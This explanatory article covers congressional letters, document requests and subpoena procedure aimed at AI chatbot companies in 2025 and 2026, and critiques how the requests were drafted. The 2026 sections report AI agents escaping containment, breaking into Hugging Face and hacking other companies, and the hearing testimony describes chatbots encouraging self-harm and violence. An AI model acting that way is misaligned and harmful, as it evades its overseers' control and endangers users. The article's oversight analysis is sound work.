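# Congressional Demands for AI Chatbot Companies' Internal Safety Research, Risk Assessments and Usage Data

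## What is a congressional document demand, and why have AI chatbot companies received them?

A congressional document demand is a call by members of the United States Congress for a company's records or answers. Since 2025, lawmakers have sent many of them to the makers of AI chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language. Some chatbots, like ChatGPT, are general assistants, while "companion" apps such as Character.AI and Replika play a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. Lawmakers have asked for the companies' research on how chatbots affect children, their risk assessments, their incident logs, and figures on who uses the products and for how long.

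Nearly all of these demands were letters that a company could decline without legal penalty. Press coverage often obscures this. For example, CADE's *Senate expands AI chatbot probe* said a Senate committee had "ordered" technology companies to hand over internal research in September 2025, but the instruction in the senator's letter began with "Please produce".

### Committees, chairs and the three instruments

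The House of Representatives and the Senate do most of their investigating through committees, and the larger committees have subcommittees with narrower fields. The party that controls the chamber supplies the chair, who calls hearings and directs the majority's staff. The senior minority-party member of a committee or subcommittee is its ranking member. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) lists twelve Republicans and ten Democrats on the full committee, with Charles Grassley of Iowa as chairman and Richard Durbin of Illinois as ranking member. The committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, which has run the best documented inquiry into chatbots, has six Republicans and five Democrats, with Josh Hawley of Missouri as chairman and Durbin as ranking member.

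Lawmakers have three instruments for obtaining records. In a preservation request, they ask a company to keep relevant material, but not to provide copies. In a document request, they ask for records or answers by letter. Neither request carries a legal penalty for declining. A subpoena is a formal order, authorized under the rules of the chamber and the committee, and the recipient must obey it unless a valid objection applies. The wording of a demand does not reliably show which of the three a company has received. In August 2025, for example, Hawley wrote that Meta "must immediately preserve all relevant records and produce responsive documents". This combined a preservation request with a document request, so the word "must" had no legal force.

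The signature block is a better guide. A committee chair writes on behalf of a body that can hold hearings and, under its rules, issue subpoenas, so the company has to consider what may follow a refusal. Members writing on their own behalf can rely only on publicity and persuasion. Members of the minority are even more limited because they cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, pointed out about one group of House Democrats. The same lawmaker can also write in different capacities within weeks, as several of those below did.

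### Why outsiders do not have these records

A chatbot company tests its own product, decides what counts as a failure and keeps the logs. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, evaluates AI products from outside and publishes risk assessments. In *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, Torney (2025) told senators that these assessments technically breach the terms of service of virtually every major platform. OpenAI's usage policies bar "unsolicited safety testing". Character.AI forbids users to misrepresent their affiliation or evade technical measures, and a tester posing as a teenager has to do both. A company may choose not to enforce such terms against a nonprofit, but it could still close the account halfway through a test.

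Outside testers, even if no one stops them, see only how the chatbot answers their own prompts. Only the company knows how often its filters miss material about self-harm, how accurately it estimates users' ages, whether teenagers heed its on-screen warnings, and what its staff have learned about compulsive use. Most companies publish model cards, which summarize a model's abilities and test results, but Torney wrote that these rarely cover risks specific to young people. Outsiders often learn more from leaks and whistleblowers.

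Torney, whose group Common Sense Media has an obvious interest in wider access, described Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Snap as highly cooperative with its assessments, and Meta, Character.AI and Replika as poorly cooperative. This cooperation is voluntary, and suing a company does not necessarily give access to its data. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of talking to chatbots on its platform. Her lawyers have reviewed the messages he sent in his last minutes, but Garcia has not been allowed to read them because the company claims them as confidential trade secrets, according to her testimony in Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*.

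### 2025: companion apps, Meta's rules and the September hearing

Lawmakers began writing to AI chatbot companies regularly after families went to court. Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, and two more families followed in December. Before that, lawmakers had sent only isolated letters. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the company's chatbots in September 2023, according to a footnote in a later letter from his office.

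On 2 April 2025 two Democratic senators, Alex Padilla of California and Peter Welch of Vermont, wrote to three makers of companion apps: Character Technologies (Character.AI), Chai Research (Chai) and Luka (Replika). In the letter to Chai, they asked the company to explain in writing how it prevented conversations from harming minors (Office of Senator Padilla, 2025). They also asked for any research on whether the safety measures worked, according to CNN's *Senators demand information from AI companion apps following kids’ safety concerns, lawsuits* (2025). The senators wrote as individual members of the minority party, not on behalf of a committee. Character.AI told CNN that it was in contact with both offices.

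A committee backed the inquiry that August, after a Reuters report on 14 August about a leaked internal Meta document. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", set out what the company's chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, to generate false medical information, and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the Reuters report as carried by Global News, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters sent questions earlier that month.

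Senior staff had approved the written rules, yet the company withdrew the worst passages only after a journalist had obtained a copy. This was strong evidence for asking companies for documents rather than just assurances.

Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg the next day. In the letter, included in the Office of Senator Hawley's *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025), he announced that the crime subcommittee would investigate whether Meta's products enabled the exploitation or deception of children, and whether Meta had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. He signed as the subcommittee's chairman and set a deadline of 19 September. Other senators, including Markey, wrote to Meta without committee authority. So did a bipartisan group of ten senators led by the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz. The Office of Senator Schatz's list of signers includes Hawley, who joined that letter as an individual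 senator.

The subcommittee held its hearing on 16 September 2025. Hawley had asked Zuckerberg to come or send a representative and had also invited other companies, but none appeared. Five witnesses testified under oath: three parents, Torney, and the psychologist Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association.

- A Texas mother, appearing as Jane Doe, said that Character.AI carried an age rating of 12 and up when her son, who has autism, downloaded it in 2023. He began to harm himself, lost 20 pounds, and was living in a residential treatment center by the time of the hearing. Chatbots had exposed him to sexual content, she said, and had told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time.
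- Garcia described chatbots that posed as romantic partners and as licensed psychotherapists. When her son confided suicidal thoughts, she said, no chatbot told him that it was not human or that he should seek help from a person.
- Matthew Raine's son Adam died in April 2025, aged 16. Raine said that ChatGPT had spent months coaching him toward suicide.

All three families are suing the companies, so their testimony gave one side of pending cases, and nobody from the companies was there to respond. The parents could describe what they found on their children's devices, but not how many other children had seen the same things or what the companies knew. Answering those questions requires internal records. Hawley made that connection in his opening statement, saying that two Meta whistleblowers had testified a week earlier that the company suppressed studies showing harm to children on its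 platforms. Durbin, from the other party, called child safety one of the few issues that unite the Judiciary Committee.

Two days later, Hawley widened the investigation to Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap. He signed these document requests as subcommittee chairman too, and asked for everything by 17 October. He wrote that the hearing had "clarified what specific evidence is necessary" for Congress to act (Office of Senator Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). An annex listed that evidence, from internal research to the hours at which minors use the products. The accompanying press release referred to several parents who had lost children to suicide, although only two of the three parents had.

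Within a fortnight, a full committee chair joined in. Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican who chairs the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), wrote with Hawley to OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet and Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Senate GOP Escalates Probe Into AI Companies Over Youth Safety* (2025) listed age verification, human auditing and the reporting of safety incidents among the subjects. The copy of the Alphabet letter that the HELP Committee published sets a deadline of 15 October for answers. In the copy to OpenAI, Cassidy signed as committee chairman and Hawley as a senator, so any committee authority behind the letters came from Cassidy.

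In the year's last round, on 16 December, Republican senators Katie Britt and James Lankford and Democratic senators Schatz and Chris Coons, acting as individual members, wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Luka, Character.AI and xAI. They focused on future conduct. According to the Office of Senator Britt's *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025), they wanted the companies to commit to timely public disclosures when they release models and to long-term research on users' psychological wellbeing.

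### 2026: violence, escaped agents and schools

On 4 June 2026 a group of House members wrote to safety executives at OpenAI and Google DeepMind about reports linking ChatGPT and Gemini to shootings and suicides. They wrote "as Members of Congress", not on behalf of a committee (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2026). A month earlier, James Comer, the chairman of the House oversight committee, had sent OpenAI a document request. He cited a House rule that lets his committee investigate "any matter" at "any time", but his request was about conflicts of interest among OpenAI's directors and officers (Comer, 2026).

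Attention then shifted to security. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing as agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the chairman and ranking member of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, jointly asked OpenAI for a briefing. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026) announced the request on 3 August.

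A week later Ramirez signed a much longer letter in a weaker capacity. In it, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI 23 questions and requested that it release the logs of the incident by 24 August. Every signature in the copy from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) has the title "Member of Congress". Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, but a caucus is a voluntary group of members with no power to investigate. On the same day he and 21 colleagues wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had hacked other companies without Anthropic's knowledge, according to the Office of Rep. Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026). Both companies sent partial replies.

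In September, Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. He did so as chair of the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, a different panel from the one behind his chatbot inquiry. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he wanted the company, by 1 October, to answer 16 questions and provide records of how it handled rogue AI activity. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to OpenAI the same week, signing simply as a senator. His letter asked for a list of every incident in which the company's agents had escaped containment (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026).

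Lawmakers returned to the subject of children on 21 October, when Hawley and Blumenthal sent Google nine questions about its AI tools in schools, including its research into potential harms to children. Keith (2026), in *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*, describes this as an inquiry by the two senators and mentions no committee. The most recent known letter is dated 29 October and came from twenty House Democrats, including Casar, again without committee authority. They asked OpenAI why it had fired three safety researchers and gave it until 13 November to answer, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

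### Subpoenas on other subjects, and from other governments

Congress has subpoenaed some of these companies, but over foreign regulation rather than chatbot safety. In November 2025 Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed OpenAI for records of its dealings with foreign governments over rules he believes threaten Americans' free speech, as Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025) reported. Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and xAI have received similar subpoenas. The companies have since produced thousands of internal documents and communications, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026).

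The publicly known subpoenas about chatbot safety come from the states. ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026) reported in June that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI in a joint investigation of possible harm to users. California's attorney general issued another subpoena after the summer's security incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. As of early December 2026, no congressional committee appears to have subpoenaed a chatbot company for its safety research.

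## Which records have the letters asked for?

Lawmakers have mostly asked chatbot companies to answer questions rather than hand over existing files. The main exceptions are Hawley's letters of August and September 2025. Both are public, so readers can check which records each request covers and where its wording would let a company hand over little.

### From a leaked rulebook to a general annex

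The August letter started from a document whose title Hawley already knew. Hawley (2025) asked Meta for five groups of records, most of them tied to the leaked "GenAI: Content Risk Standards":

- Every version of the standards, including drafts, redlines (copies with the edits marked), regional variants, and the policies that came before and after.
- Records of deployment and enforcement. These included a list of the products and models that the standards governed, the specifications of the filters, the guidelines for people who rate the model's answers, any known gaps, and the controls for minors. Hawley also wanted to know what Meta does when a user's age is unknown.
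- Risk reviews and incident reports that mention minors, sexual or romantic role-play, in-person meetings, medical advice, self-harm or criminal exploitation, along with anything that staff prepared for senior leaders on these risks.
- Public claims about child safety and medical advice, including drafts and talking points, whether Meta meant them for users, advertisers, app stores, Congress or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices.
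- The "decision trail" for changes to the standards: who made them, when and why, whom they told, and what then changed in the products.

The annex to the September letters (Hawley, 2025) names no internal document, because the letters went to five companies and requests about one Meta document would not have applied to the other four. It has 14 numbered items under four headings: research and knowledge of harm (items 1 to 3), design and engagement (4 to 7), incidents and harms involving children (8 to 13), and documents (14). Compared with the August letter, the annex drops the request for public claims and adds requests about features that hold users' attention and figures on how much people use the products.

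His headings do not quite match the kinds of record he wanted. Items 9 to 13, for example, are requests for usage figures but come under "incidents". The table sorts the requests in both letters by kind of record, leaving out item 14, which applies to everything in the annex.

| Kind of record | Letter to Meta, 15 August | Annex, 18 September (item numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments and research | Safety reviews, red-team reports, risk registers, briefings for senior leaders | Tests and assessments of effects on minors (1); efforts to study those effects (2); warnings from outsiders (3) |
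| Engagement-design records | None | Features meant to increase use (4); how the company weighed them against safety (5); simulated relationships and dependency (6) |
| Incident records | Incident logs and post-mortems | Harmful replies to minors (8) |
| Usage data | None | Users by plan (9); users under 18 by plan (10); hours of use (11); hours of use by under-18s (12); changed birth dates (13) |
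| Decision records | Versions of the standards, enforcement rules, public claims, decision trail | Safeguards past and present (7); parts of 2 and 5 |

### What these records contain

A risk assessment is a company's written evaluation of how a product could cause harm, how likely that is and what would reduce it. Staff typically write one before a launch, and a manager accepts whatever risk remains. A risk register is a running list of known dangers and the person responsible for each. A red-team report records a test in which people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully. A useful one gives the prompts, the model version and how often the model failed.

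Companies publish summaries of some of this work. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5 with a 3 October update on conversations the company chose for their difficulty. The August version met OpenAI's standard in about 27% of the mental health tests and the October version in about 93%. On emotional reliance, where a user starts to depend on the chatbot instead of people, the score rose from 51% to 98%.

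A legislator would want to know when OpenAI learned about the 27%. The tests were new, so staff may have discovered the problem only while fixing it, or they may have suspected it when they released the August version. The published scores fit both possibilities, but dated internal test records and messages would show which happened. The answer would affect whether Congress should require testing before release or faster repairs afterwards.

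OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) raises a similar problem. The company simulated long conversations about self-harm with its new default models for ChatGPT. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave acceptable replies 90.1% of the time, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI called the drop statistically significant but reported that experiments with live users had shown no increase in bad replies. It released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. That may have been reasonable. An internal risk assessment would show who made the decision, what the live experiments measured, and whether anyone argued for a delay.

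Items 2 and 3 of the annex concern what a company knew more than its test results. In item 3, Hawley asked for warnings from researchers, advocacy groups and regulators, and for the company's response to each. A dated warning makes it hard for a company to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Item 2 covers attempts to study effects on children, including whether anyone suppressed or delayed those attempts. That question might make companies warier of starting such studies.

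An engagement-design record shows how a company chose or tested features to increase use, time spent or return visits. Many are reports of A/B tests, in which a company gives two groups of users different versions of a feature and compares their behavior. If a companion app tested a character that sends the first message each morning, the report might give the extra minutes users spent per day and the share who came back the next day. If staff never looked at distress or lost sleep, a legislator could argue for requiring companies to measure those effects. If staff found harm and launched the feature anyway, the legislator would have a much stronger case for restricting the feature itself.

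The wording of the engagement items makes them easy to avoid. In item 4 Hawley asked for features "intended to increase engagement", and a company can say that it intended every feature to be useful. He could have avoided an argument about intentions by asking for all features whose tests measured time spent or return visits. A company can't answer item 6 as written without conceding that its product fosters dependency, because Hawley asked how the products simulate relationships, offer emotional validation "or otherwise foster dependency".

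Hawley could have asked for the company's own definition instead. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company keeps detailed internal guides to sensitive conversations, one of which distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. With that guide, senators could see how OpenAI distinguishes the two and compare its guide with those of companies that sell companionship.

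An incident record is a log, report or review of a case in which a chatbot produced or failed to block harmful content. A log entry might contain the date, the model version, the relevant part of the conversation, how the company found out, and a severity rating. After a serious case, staff may also write a post-mortem on the cause and the repair. Lawmakers could use these records to see how long repairs took and whether the same failure came back. The records could also help a company, for instance by showing that its staff fixed a fault within hours of the first report.

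Usage data are needed to interpret the incident records. Five hundred harmful replies would be a very different problem for an app with 50,000 teenage users than for one with 50 million. In items 9 to 12, Hawley asked for the number of users and their average hours of use, both overall and for under-18s. He split the hours at 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. local time, presumably to find out how many children were talking to chatbots overnight. Time and age are harder to measure than these items suggest, but companies do hold such figures. According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026, a year after Hawley's deadline.

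Decision records show how a company arrived at its rules. Hawley's August letter asked for redlines because a final text does not show who added a sentence or who tried to remove it. Redlines of Meta's standards could show senators when the passage on romantic conversations with children was added and whether anyone who approved the document had objected. Regional variants could be just as useful, because Meta would struggle to argue that stricter rules were impractical in the United States if it had applied them in another country.

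The drafts of public statements bear on another question Hawley was investigating, whether Meta had misled the public or regulators. Investigators can test that by comparing what Meta told outsiders with what its staff told one another at the time. Much of that internal discussion never reaches a formal document, which is probably why Hawley told Meta to preserve chat messages, task trackers, text messages and even personal devices that staff used for work.

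### Written answers and existing documents

The Office of Senator Hawley announced the September letters as a demand for "all communications" related to the companies' chatbot policies, but the annex does not contain that phrase. In 13 of the 14 items, Hawley asked the company to write an answer. Nine of those items begin with "Identify" and four with "Describe". By contrast, almost everything requested in the August letter should already have existed in Meta's files. The clearest exception is the list of products that the standards governed, which Meta may have had to compile.

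Written answers are short enough for a busy senator to read, and they can cover matters that nobody wrote down at the time. But the company writes them for Congress, usually with lawyers, after a problem has arisen. For example, a company could answer item 5, on how it weighed engaging features against children's safety, with two paragraphs about its commitment to both. The minutes of the meeting where staff approved a particular feature would be much more informative, because staff weren't writing for senators.

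The difference would matter even more if the subcommittee issued a subpoena. A subpoena for documents covers only existing records, so the subcommittee would first have to rewrite most of the annex.

In item 1 of the annex, Hawley asked each company to identify its safety tests and risk assessments, with their dates, scope and results. A company could meet that request with a table. Only item 14, the last in the annex, covers the assessments themselves, with their reasoning and awkward details.

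### Problems in the drafting

Item 14 reads in full: "All documents related to each of the questions raised in this annex." For some items, this is far more than needed. Item 9 covers the number of users on each type of plan, which a company can give in a few figures. All documents related to that question would include invoices, sales forecasts and emails about subscriptions. Item 7 covers every current and past safeguard, so the related documents would include most of what a safety team has produced. For item 8, they would include the conversations of the children concerned.

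Hawley set almost no limits on his requests and gave the companies 29 days to respond. The annex does not define "document", name the departments whose files matter most, or specify what the company should send first. Only the questions about hours of use are limited to a time period, the last 12 months.

A catch-all request has advantages, and it keeps them even with a start date and a list of priorities. Senators cannot name files they have never seen, and a company might leave out an important record because its title did not match a narrower request. Committee staff can also narrow a broad request in conversation with the company's lawyers. Hawley did invite companies to discuss a confidentiality agreement. Without a start date and priorities, however, a company can send thousands of harmless pages and truthfully say it has begun to comply. Excessive breadth may also give the company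 a legal objection.

Hawley's August letter has a better model. He asked for "documents sufficient to establish" who decided what. This wording lets a company choose a small set of records, perhaps twenty pages, as long as they prove this.

Very broad language makes more sense when the recipient only has to keep records. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, State attorneys general (2026) told the company to preserve "all materials relating in any way" to a list of subjects, and warned that failing to do so could lead to sanctions if a lawsuit followed. OpenAI could comply by not deleting those materials. But to produce records, someone has to find them, read them and remove private information, so every unnecessary page adds work.

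Item 5 of the annex refers to the features "identified in II.1", but no item has that number because the items run from 1 to 14 without restarting under each heading. Hawley must have meant item 4, the first one under heading II, and a company acting in good faith would read it that way.

The slip in item 13 is more serious. Hawley asked how many times a company had "tracked a user in the State" who registered with a birth date under 13 and changed it to over 13 within an hour. This is a clever question, because a child turned away for being too young may try again with a different birthday. But the annex doesn't specify which state. The item could cover Missouri, which Hawley represents, the company's home state, or the whole country, and each reading gives a different number. The phrase would be natural in a request from a state attorney general, an office Hawley once held in Missouri,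 but the letter doesn't show where the wording came from.

The word "tracked" is also a problem, because a company that never recorded changes of birth date could truthfully answer zero and look better than one that monitored them carefully. Asking first whether the company records such changes would have fixed this.

### Why nobody can list "all instances"

Item 8 is the most important request in the annex and the hardest to answer. In it, Hawley asked for "all instances" in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or sexual interactions in conversations with minors, or had failed to block content related to those subjects. Read literally, "content related to" suicide includes a reply that gives a teenager a crisis line number.

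OpenAI's figures give an idea of the scale. On 27 October 2025, ten days after Hawley's deadline, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate comes to

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users by February 2026. The post does not update the 0.15% figure. If that share had stayed the same, it would have represented about 1.35 million people.

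The 1.2 million figure counts people in distress, of all ages, many of whom may have received a good reply. Answering item 8 would also require the share of these users who were under 18 and the share of replies that went wrong, and the October post gives neither. OpenAI did say that recent changes had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by an estimated 65%, but it did not give the starting rate. A 65% cut would bring a starting rate of 10% down to 3.5%, or a rate of 1% down to 0.35%. With one reply for each of the 1.2 million people, that would mean 42,000 or 4,200 bad replies a week.

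Test scores don't show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. OpenAI reported in the same post that the new GPT-5 gave acceptable replies in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. OpenAI had picked those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the other 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. In August 2026 OpenAI published its first tests specifically for users under 18. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.7% on self-harm but only 80.8% on eating disorders, and the company again warned against reading the scores as frequencies. The scores are still useful for finding weak areas, which evidently include eating disorders.

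A company could try to search its records for every bad reply, but automated filters make many mistakes when the target is rare. OpenAI explained this as a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe conversations that the system finds. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, which is 500 in every million. If a filter caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, to use invented error rates, it would find 450 real cases, miss 50, and flag about 1,000 harmless messages. More than two-thirds of the flagged messages would be false alarms.

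People would then have to check the flagged messages. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. Careful reviewers also disagree. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists judge whether its model's replies were desirable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

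So a complete and accurate answer to item 8 is impossible for a product of this size. The companies would have had to say so or send whatever cases they had on file. Sending only those cases would make a company with good detection look less safe than one that barely looked, because it would have found more of them.

### A version of item 8 that a company could answer

A better request would ask for a rate and the method behind it, together with the worst individual cases. It might read:

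> Provide the following for each chatbot product from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025. (a) Estimate how often the chatbot encouraged self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, gave instructions for them, or took part in sexual conversation, when talking with users the company knew or believed were under 18. Give a separate rate for each subject, based on a sample of real conversations, with the sample size and margin of error. (b) Produce documents sufficient to show how the company drew the sample, estimated users' ages, defined a harmful reply, and checked its reviewers and filters for mistakes. (c) Produce the incident records for the 50 cases the company rated most serious, and for every case in which it knows that a user under 18 died or needed hospital treatment. Remove details that would identify users. (d) If the company has never estimated these rates, say so, and produce documents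 sufficient to show whether anyone proposed doing so.

A simple random sample would find almost nothing for part (a). Suppose the chatbot mishandles 5% of the messages that show suicidal thinking. With 0.05% of all messages in that group, there would be 25 bad replies per million messages, and a random sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. Sampling from messages that a filter has already flagged works much better. With the invented filter above, 10,000 flagged messages would include about 3,100 real cases and 155 bad replies, enough to put the failure rate between roughly 4.2% and 5.8%. The company would need a separate and much larger check of unflagged messages to learn about the cases its filter misses.

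OpenAI already makes similar estimates. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, it estimates rates of disallowed content in de-identified conversations that resemble ordinary traffic. A senator who asked for such estimates for minors would be asking OpenAI to extend existing work, although a smaller company might have to start from nothing.

The same document contains a good argument for part (b). GPT-5.5 did worse than its predecessor on a test for hateful content, and OpenAI traced this to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies permit. A legislator who has only the score cannot tell whether a change comes from the model or from the way the company measures it.

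The redraft includes part (c) because a low rate can hide terrible cases. If one in a thousand of the 1.2 million people received a harmful reply, that would be 1,200 people every week. The redraft leaves a lot to the company, which estimates the rates and decides which cases count as most serious. The rule about deaths and hospital treatment limits that discretion, and the methods in part (b) would let an outside expert look for choices that favor the company. A company would still have some room to make itself look good, but it could not claim that the request is impossible to answer.

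### What other lawmakers asked for

The other letters about children are narrower and depend more on the companies' own descriptions. In April 2025 Padilla and Welch put four questions to the makers of companion apps. The letter from the Office of Senator Padilla covers safety measures, training data, the number of safety staff and when the company hired them, and the wellbeing of workers who handle disturbing material. The staffing question is a good one because the number of safety staff is easier to check than a company's description of its safety culture.

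Cassidy and Hawley asked OpenAI six questions that September and requested no documents. Several begin with "Does OpenAI have" and could be answered very briefly. For example, "yes" would be a complete answer to whether the company has internal procedures to identify and track "adverse events", a term from drug safety. The senators also asked about human auditing to make sure that children and teenagers are not using ChatGPT, although OpenAI openly offers it to teenagers.

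The four senators who wrote in December 2025 were interested in what companies tell the public. In their letter, which Senator Brian Schatz's office published in *Schatz, Britt, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, they compared model cards to nutrition labels. They complained that developers decide for themselves which releases are major and might not update the cards while a model is in use. Better cards would help parents and researchers as well as Congress, but they are a poor substitute for internal records because companies write them for publication.

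The 2026 letters about escaped agents cover a different subject, but some of their questions are better drafted. In one of 23 questions to OpenAI, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, House Democrats asked how often in the past year a model inside the company had acted outside its authorized limits. They wanted the events sorted by whether they happened in training, testing or internal use, and they asked how many OpenAI had disclosed. That question has a period, a definition and categories, all of which item 8 lacks. The members also asked for the model's written reasoning from the failed test or, if OpenAI would not provide it, a detailed account of what the reasoning showed. They also asked whether OpenAI believed it had found every unauthorized action and, if not, what prevented a full count. A similar question would have suited item 8 because it lets a company admit that its records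 are incomplete.

Blumenthal's request that September for a list of escapes resembles item 8 in form. It is more realistic because escapes should be far less common than bad replies to teenagers, though OpenAI could list only the escapes it had noticed. In the last question of his letter, he asked whether OpenAI or its board had rejected or failed to carry out any recommendations from the safety committee that advises the board, and he requested any such recommendations. These are probably a handful of documents, and they would show what OpenAI's own safety advisers wanted that the company did not do.

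## Who in Congress can turn a request into a legal order?

House Rule XI and Senate Rule XXVI let committees and subcommittees issue subpoenas, and each committee's own rules determine who may use that power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026), most House committees let the chair act alone, while most Senate chairs need the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote. Hawley's chatbot inquiry is in the Senate, where subpoenas are harder to get.

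### Why Hawley could only ask

Under Rule IX of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Rules of Procedure*, the chair of the full committee may subpoena witnesses or records with the ranking member's agreement or by a vote of the committee. The rule does not mention subcommittee chairs, so Hawley could only make requests, although his office said in a September 2025 press release that he "chairs the committee".

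Senate Rule XXVI covers subcommittees as well as committees, so Hawley might have argued that his subcommittee could vote on a subpoena by itself. But the Judiciary Committee's rules have no procedure for such a vote, and a company could have challenged the subpoena.

The usual path from a letter to a subpoena would have been:

1. Hawley persuades Grassley to seek a subpoena, and their staff turn the questions into a list of existing records. The Senate's lawyers can advise on whether the draft is legally sound.
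2. Grassley asks Durbin, the ranking member, to agree. If Durbin does, the committee doesn't need to meet. Grassley signs the subpoena or designates another member to sign it, who could be Hawley.
3. If Durbin refuses, Grassley puts the subpoena on the agenda of a committee meeting, normally with three days' notice. Any member can then delay it for a week or until the next meeting, whichever is later.
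4. Nine members, including at least two from the minority, attend the meeting. Without them the committee has no quorum and cannot do business.
5. Members debate the subpoena and may offer amendments, as they would for a bill. If anyone objects to ending the debate, the chair needs twelve votes to end it, including one from the minority.
6. A majority votes for the subpoena, and Grassley or his designee signs it.

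Republicans could win the final vote with their twelve seats, but they would need two Democrats in the room and one Democratic vote to end a debate. Democrats could block a subpoena if they all stayed away.

Getting Durbin's agreement to a subpoena about chatbots and children would have been much simpler than holding a vote, and he might well have given it. At the September 2025 hearing he had called child safety a unifying issue. Senator Josh Hawley's office announced in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that on 30 April 2026 the full committee unanimously approved his bill, which would ban AI companions for minors. The two parties were clearly not deadlocked on the subject, though senators who vote for a bill might still refuse to subpoena a company's files.

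Grassley was in the best position to seek a subpoena, but he kept writing letters. Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg in March 2026, and their footnotes listed three letters that Grassley had sent him in 2025. He may have expected more from negotiation than from a legal fight. Rule IX also covers witnesses at subcommittee hearings, so Grassley could have subpoenaed Zuckerberg to testify at Hawley's hearing if Durbin had agreed.

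### How a committee vote can go wrong

The Judiciary Committee's November 2023 vote shows why a chair would rather have the ranking member's agreement. Democrats held the majority, and their chairman, Durbin, wanted to subpoena Harlan Crow, a Republican donor, and Leonard Leo, a conservative legal activist, about gifts to Supreme Court justices.

According to Roll Call's *Senate Democrats authorize subpoenas related to Supreme Court ethics probe*, the proposal had been on the committee's agenda for weeks, and Republicans had offered many amendments. On the day of the vote, they also left Durbin only minutes by invoking the "two-hour rule", which restricts committee meetings once the Senate has been in session for two hours.

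When Durbin called the vote, Lindsey Graham, the senior Republican, tried to raise a point of order, a formal objection that a meeting is breaking the rules. Durbin refused to hear it and told the clerk to call the roll. The other Republicans had already left the room, and Graham followed before the vote ended. The result was 11 to 0, with only Democrats voting.

Crow's office called the result an "invalid subpoena" and said that the Democrats had violated the committee's rules, but it did not name a rule in the statement as Roll Call quoted it. A vote like this would be open to two objections under the committee's current rules. The walkout might have left fewer than the two minority members needed for a quorum, and eleven votes are one short of the twelve needed to end a debate.

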